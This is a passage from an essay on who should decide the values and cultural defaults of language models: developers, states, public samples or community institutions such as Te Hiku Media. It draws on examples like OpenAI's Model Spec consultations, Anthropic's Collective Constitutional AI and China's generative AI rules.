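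OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) sets out the company's policy on local adaptation. The company wants to offer governments versions of its models that suit their countries, and it was piloting a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that uses the local curriculum. In ChatGPT, localisation may affect language or tone but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If a country's law requires OpenAI to leave something out, the company promises that each reply will tell the user what kind of information is missing and why.

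These limits would stop a government from quietly buying a version of ChatGPT that presents the government's opinions as facts, but they depend on a judgement about what balance is. OpenAI wants models to give each view attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it, which leaves open whose acceptance counts. A view of marriage that 70% of people hold in one town may have very little support worldwide. The company also wants models to add cultural context when they present "less mainstream" traditions. One of its examples is the *jirga*, a council of elders that settles disputes in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan, although jirgas are mainstream in the villages that rely on them. The recommended answer is respectful and mentions both the council's local standing and the criticism of its rulings.

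Businesses that build products on OpenAI's models have more freedom, because the company encourages them to follow its commitments on localisation but doesn't require it. In one of the document's examples, a business instructs a model to argue against affirmative action, and OpenAI notes that the user may not know about the instruction. Similarly, a matchmaking firm in Lahore could perhaps build a chatbot that always takes the parents' side, as long as it kept to OpenAI's stricter rules.

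According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can propose changes to the Model Spec. Dozens of staff have written parts of the text, and a group from several departments approves the final version. The public can send comments, which the company treats as one of several sources of ideas. OpenAI acknowledges that intelligence alone isn't enough for a model to know which trade-offs to make on ethical questions. That is a good reason for people to make the decision, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI's employees should be the ones to make it.

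Developers do best at letting people contest and correct their decisions. Published rules help a user tell a fault from a deliberate policy, and a company can act quickly on a complaint if it wants to. Developers do worse on accountability, because they answer mainly to investors, courts and paying customers. Being able to switch to another model helps users less than it seems, since most leading models lean towards the same values. Developers have almost no claim to authorisation, because someone who signs up for a chatbot accepts its terms of use only for themselves and doesn't appoint the company to decide what other people will hear.

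### States

A democratic government can claim this authority because its citizens chose it and can remove it. Courts can review what it does, and its laws apply to every developer. It can also pay for work on a language that companies ignore because too few people speak it.

China has the best-known rules on the values models must express. The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services in July 2023. Under Article 4, providers must uphold "core socialist values" and may not generate content that, for example, incites subversion of state power, harms the country's image or undermines national unity. Article 8 covers labelling, the stage at which a community's ratings enter training. Developers who use human labellers must write clear rules for them, train them and check samples of their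 work. The measures cover only services offered to the public in mainland China.

In February 2024 China's cybersecurity standards committee set more specific tests for these duties. Developers need a bank of at least 500 questions that a model should refuse to answer, and another 500 that it should not refuse, on subjects that include Chinese culture, customs and history. The second set prevents a model from passing by avoiding everything sensitive. A national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025.

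The Chinese government can enforce its choice of values more effectively than any other candidate, but enforcement isn't one of the four tests. Users may complain to a provider or report it to the authorities for breaking the rules, but the measures give citizens no way to contest the rules themselves. Many Chinese people may well endorse the required values, but it is hard to know how many without competitive elections or a free press, and Uyghurs or Tibetans who disagree take a risk by saying so.

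Gabriel rejects the idea that whoever happens to govern a territory has the right to decide how people use AI there. Some governments support oppressive practices, and some of these practices are popular, so he thinks developers may need to build in limits that no government can remove. He gives two other reasons to look beyond national principles. Decent people with different moral outlooks often come into conflict, and models that each reflect one country's outlook could reproduce that conflict between countries. AI may also be hard to divide along borders, just as the internet's original design still affects how people use it everywhere, despite decades of government intervention.

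Winning an election gives a government some authority to decide which perspective a model is taught, but it doesn't settle the question. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which directs federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma. It applies to what the government buys, so private users can still choose other models, although a company might find it simpler to change one model for everyone. Americans had elected Trump but had not voted on this definition of neutrality, and people in Lagos who use American models had no vote in the election.

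Many communities also don't correspond to a single state. Kurdish speakers live mainly in Turkey, Iraq, Iran and Syria, and no one government can speak for all of them. A government that represents most of its citizens may still have a history of suppressing a minority's language.

### Asking a sample of the public

A developer can't easily hold an election, but it can ask a sample of people what they want. Two companies have tried this on a fairly large scale.

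*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Anthropic trains its models partly with a "constitution", a set of written principles that a model uses to judge its own answers. The researchers asked roughly 1,000 Americans, balanced by age, gender, income and region, what the principles should be. Participants voted on one another's statements on an online platform called Polis and could add new ones. They produced 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes.

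The researchers turned the statements with broad support into a constitution and trained a model on it. About half of the ideas in this public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's, but it put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The model trained on it showed less bias in all nine social categories of BBQ, the stereotyping test, than one trained on Anthropic's constitution, and the two did about equally well on language and mathematics.

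Participants therefore influenced a real model, but the researchers kept control of the process. They wrote the first statements, removed those they considered hateful or irrelevant, left out those that divided participants, and reworded the rest as principles. The divisive statements included one that put the common good above individual liberty and another that did the opposite. The constitution records what Americans agreed on, so it would help little with a question about family duty and a cousin's wedding. Anthropic did not turn the experimental model into its product, but in 2024 it added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3.

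OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a more international exercise, with about 1,000 participants in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each participant ranked four possible replies to each of 5 to 20 prompts that the researchers had chosen, and gave reasons. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language. OpenAI did not ask them to comment on the Model Spec itself.

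To compare these rankings with its rules, OpenAI had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same replies according to the Model Spec. The model's rankings matched people's about 80% of the time. OpenAI points out that the model had already been trained on human preference data, which probably affected how it interpreted the rules. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training, which makes it weaker support for the rules.

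The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers, and in some cases a model, turned them into proposals for new wording. The company's internal reviewers then accepted, postponed or rejected the proposals. Nobody checked with the participants that the proposals reflected what they meant.

OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the exercise, reports that OpenAI accepted a change clarifying that models may write persuasive political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic or politician. That wording appears in the October 2025 Model Spec. According to the summary, many participants also wanted models to write political content tailored to particular people, and a large share wanted them to write erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI rejected the first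 idea because of the risk of large-scale political manipulation and postponed the second until it had better safeguards.

OpenAI's refusal on political targeting may well have been wise, since the participants had judged single replies and didn't have to consider what would happen if millions of people used the same feature. But even if its reasons were good, the company made the decision and the public advised. OpenAI is open about this, and its list of limitations includes a concern that a process with so many automated parts may not provide enough legitimacy.

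Less than two months later, OpenAI announced that it would allow erotic content after all. When critics objected, its chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the company was "not the elected moral police of the world", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Fortune*. The remark is a fair argument against forbidding things to adults, and it applies equally to the company's other defaults, which nobody elected it to choose either. In the Model Spec it published later that month, OpenAI still told models not to write erotica in most contexts.

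Shortening a list of people's criteria for a good reply can leave out minority views. In *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), the same participants who ranked replies also rated and wrote criteria, such as "present both sides". The researchers published these criteria in two versions. The full version has about 15 criteria per prompt, many of them in conflict. The short version keeps up to four that are popular and compatible, and the researchers warn that it often reflects the dominant perspectives among the participants.

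One prompt was about the economic advantages of polygyny, in which a man has several wives, in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted the reply to explain the Islamic context, some wanted it to point out patriarchal power, and others wanted no moral or religious commentary. The short version specifies a neutral tone, cited economic advantages, simple analogies and a mention of gender equality, but omits the Islamic context. Senegal isn't in OpenAI's published lists of participants' countries, so people with no experience of the practice probably decided what a good answer about it contains.

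Hitzig and colleagues then tested whether the criteria predicted which replies people would prefer. Both versions predicted individual choices only a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip, but they predicted the group's combined ranking better. A company that follows such criteria can please the group on average and still often disappoint individual members.

A sample of the public includes a wider range of people than a company's staff, especially if it is as balanced as Anthropic's. But the participants have no continuing role. Other Kenyans haven't authorized a participant from Kenya to speak for them and can't question or replace her, and she can't insist on anything after the study. A company could strengthen the process by promising beforehand to adopt the result within stated limits, or to publish a reason for every proposal it rejects. It could also invite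 the same people back to judge the new model.

### Communities' own institutions

Some communities have organisations that can refuse the use of community data as well as advise on it. Indigenous peoples have done the most to work out what control over data should involve, partly because outsiders have often collected their knowledge, languages and blood samples without giving them a say.

In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance, which are unrelated to the CARE dataset. The letters stand for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Under them, Indigenous peoples should benefit from data about them and have the authority to decide how others use it. Those who use the data should support Indigenous self-determination, and people's rights and wellbeing should come first at every stage. The alliance wrote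 these principles to complement the FAIR principles for making scientific data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. Data can be reusable in that sense even if the people it describes never agreed to its reuse.

In 2018 Te Hiku Media, a broadcaster that belongs to five Māori *iwi* (tribes) in the far north of New Zealand, asked Māori speakers to read phrases aloud so that it could build speech recognition for their language. About 2,500 people signed up, and within ten days they had recorded more than 300 hours of speech. Companies later asked for the recordings, but Te Hiku turned them down. Under its licence, which is based on *kaitiakitanga* (guardianship), Te Hiku looks after the data on the speakers' behalf without claiming to own it, and allows others to use it only in ways that benefit Māori.

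On most of the tests, Te Hiku does better than any developer, state or survey. It belongs to the iwi, and the contributors knew who was asking and why. They live near the people in charge and can complain to them in person. Because Te Hiku also builds the software, it can correct a mistake without having to persuade a foreign company.

A community can control only the data it holds. Even if it guards its best recordings, a company can train a model on others. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recogniser trained on more than 1,300 hours of Māori audio that the company had gathered from the web. Members of Te Hiku objected that outsiders were again taking the language without permission. Te Hiku's experience also concerns speech recognition, and people would disagree much more about what a chatbot should say about a funeral than about which word a speaker has pronounced.

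In the research note *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering*, Chang (2026) works out what such authority would need to cover for a language model, using the example of Hakka, a Chinese language whose speakers in Taiwan have been shifting to Mandarin. Chang worries that models could speed up this shift. If a task takes less effort in Mandarin, people may stop using Hakka for it even though they still value the language. Models could also make Hakka more uniform by replacing local vocabulary with a standard form.

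More data wouldn't fix this by itself. Chang thinks communities need a say over who may collect material, what uses are acceptable, which errors matter, how to correct them, and whether anyone may reuse the data or the model's output. Permission for one of these doesn't imply permission for the others. For example, people who chat with a model in Hakka haven't agreed to let a company train on their conversations just by chatting.

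Chang distinguishes consultation from decision rights that a community can enforce. An observer can tell which one a community has by checking whether its corrections change what the system does afterwards. Suppose a Hakka panel tells a developer that its model keeps replacing a local kinship term with the Mandarin one. If the developer thanks the panel and changes nothing, the panel has no authority over the model, however often they meet.

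A community's right to correct a system is easier to grant for some parts than for others. A developer can quickly change a list of facts that the model uses or a test that it must pass before release. Removing the influence of particular ratings from a trained model is much harder and may require retraining. A community negotiating with a developer therefore has good reason to ask for control over the tests and a veto over release, as well as rights over the data.

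Chang predicts that models will make fewer serious cultural errors when communities have real authority over evaluation and correction. This is plausible, since members notice errors that outsiders miss, as the Xhosa and Luo readers of the diabetes stories did. But the paper is theoretical and reports no experiment. Even if the prediction were wrong, there would still be a case for community authority, because that case rests partly on who has the right to decide.

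### Communities that nobody speaks for

Most communities have nothing like Te Hiku. Arabic speakers have the Arab League, but its members are governments. Ohanaeze Ndigbo, a prominent Igbo association in Nigeria, claims to speak for Igbo people everywhere, but many Igbo people dispute this. Taiwan's Hakka Affairs Council is part of the central government and can't represent Hakka speakers in Malaysia.

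A recognised body can also represent its own members poorly. Chang warns that arrangements for evaluating models may favour official experts, speakers of the dominant varieties and people with better access to technology. Chang proposes checking how a community shares out its decision rights, and recording disagreements over what is authentic as facts about the community rather than errors in the data. Okin's advice to hear a group's young women separately would fit well here, since a council of elders may be the right body to decide who can record a ritual but not what a model tells a daughter who doesn't want to marry.

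It would usually be better for a developer to consult several organisations that disagree with one another, along with people who belong to none of them, and to publish who took part. Treating the approval of the most senior organisation available as the community's would be convenient, but it could give one faction a power it never had before. The developer could also limit each decision to one product and a fixed period, so that people who were left out can reopen it.

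The strength of a decision-maker's mandate should also determine whether the model only reports a community's view, adapts its advice to that view, or endorses it. Any careful developer may train a model to report that most families in a town expect to choose a daughter's husband, because that is a factual claim. Adapting advice to that expectation requires local knowledge but little authority, as long as the user remains free to ignore it. Training a model to tell a daughter that the families are right would require a mandate from the people concerned, including her. If no one has such a mandate, the developer should leave the question open.

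### Can participation do harm?

Some researchers think participation without power can do harm. In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Sloane, Moss and colleagues distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. People who label data are doing work, often without recognition. A company that asks people questions is consulting them, but it still decides what to do with their answers. Participation as justice would require lasting relationships in which communities share power. The researchers warn of "participation-washing", in which a company presents work or consultation as justice.

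In *Power to the People?* (2022), Birhane, Isaac, Gabriel and colleagues are more hopeful but share the worry. They point out that participation can serve very different ends, from improving a product's performance to letting a community explore what it wants from technology. They warn that companies can co-opt participation, and that including people in a project doesn't make it democratic. One of their case studies is the struggle for Māori control over data.

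By this standard, rating answers for CARE was work, and OpenAI's exercise was consultation. OpenAI's participants could explain their rankings and write their own criteria, but OpenAI chose the prompts. It asked what a good reply to each prompt would be and did not ask whether a company should set moral defaults for the world.

Defenders of these projects can reply that the alternative, for now, is usually no public input, which leaves staff in a few cities to choose the defaults. The Americans who took part in Anthropic's experiment helped to produce a less biased model, and one of their principles, on disability rights, reached a product with millions of users. Even limited consultation can reveal an objection that nobody inside the company had thought of. Insisting on a full transfer of power could also mean waiting for institutions that may never exist, while models keep giving American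 answers.

This is a good reason to keep asking the public, but it doesn't answer the charge that companies use participation to claim an authority they haven't received. Public input can improve a decision without making it legitimate, and most of the evidence for it, such as lower bias scores, is about the quality of the decision. Participants' power is easiest to judge when they want something the company doesn't. OpenAI's participants asked for tailored political content and didn't get it, while Te Hiku could refuse to hand over its recordings.

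Consultation is probably worth having if the company tells participants in advance which decisions are open to change, explains afterwards what it did with their views, and doesn't overstate the result. An advisory panel in Lahore would catch many mistakes in a model's advice about marriage, including some that could put a woman in danger. But if the company then advertised the model as approved by the people of Lahore, a woman who objected to its advice would find it harder to get her objection taken seriously, because the company could tell her that her own community had agreed to it.
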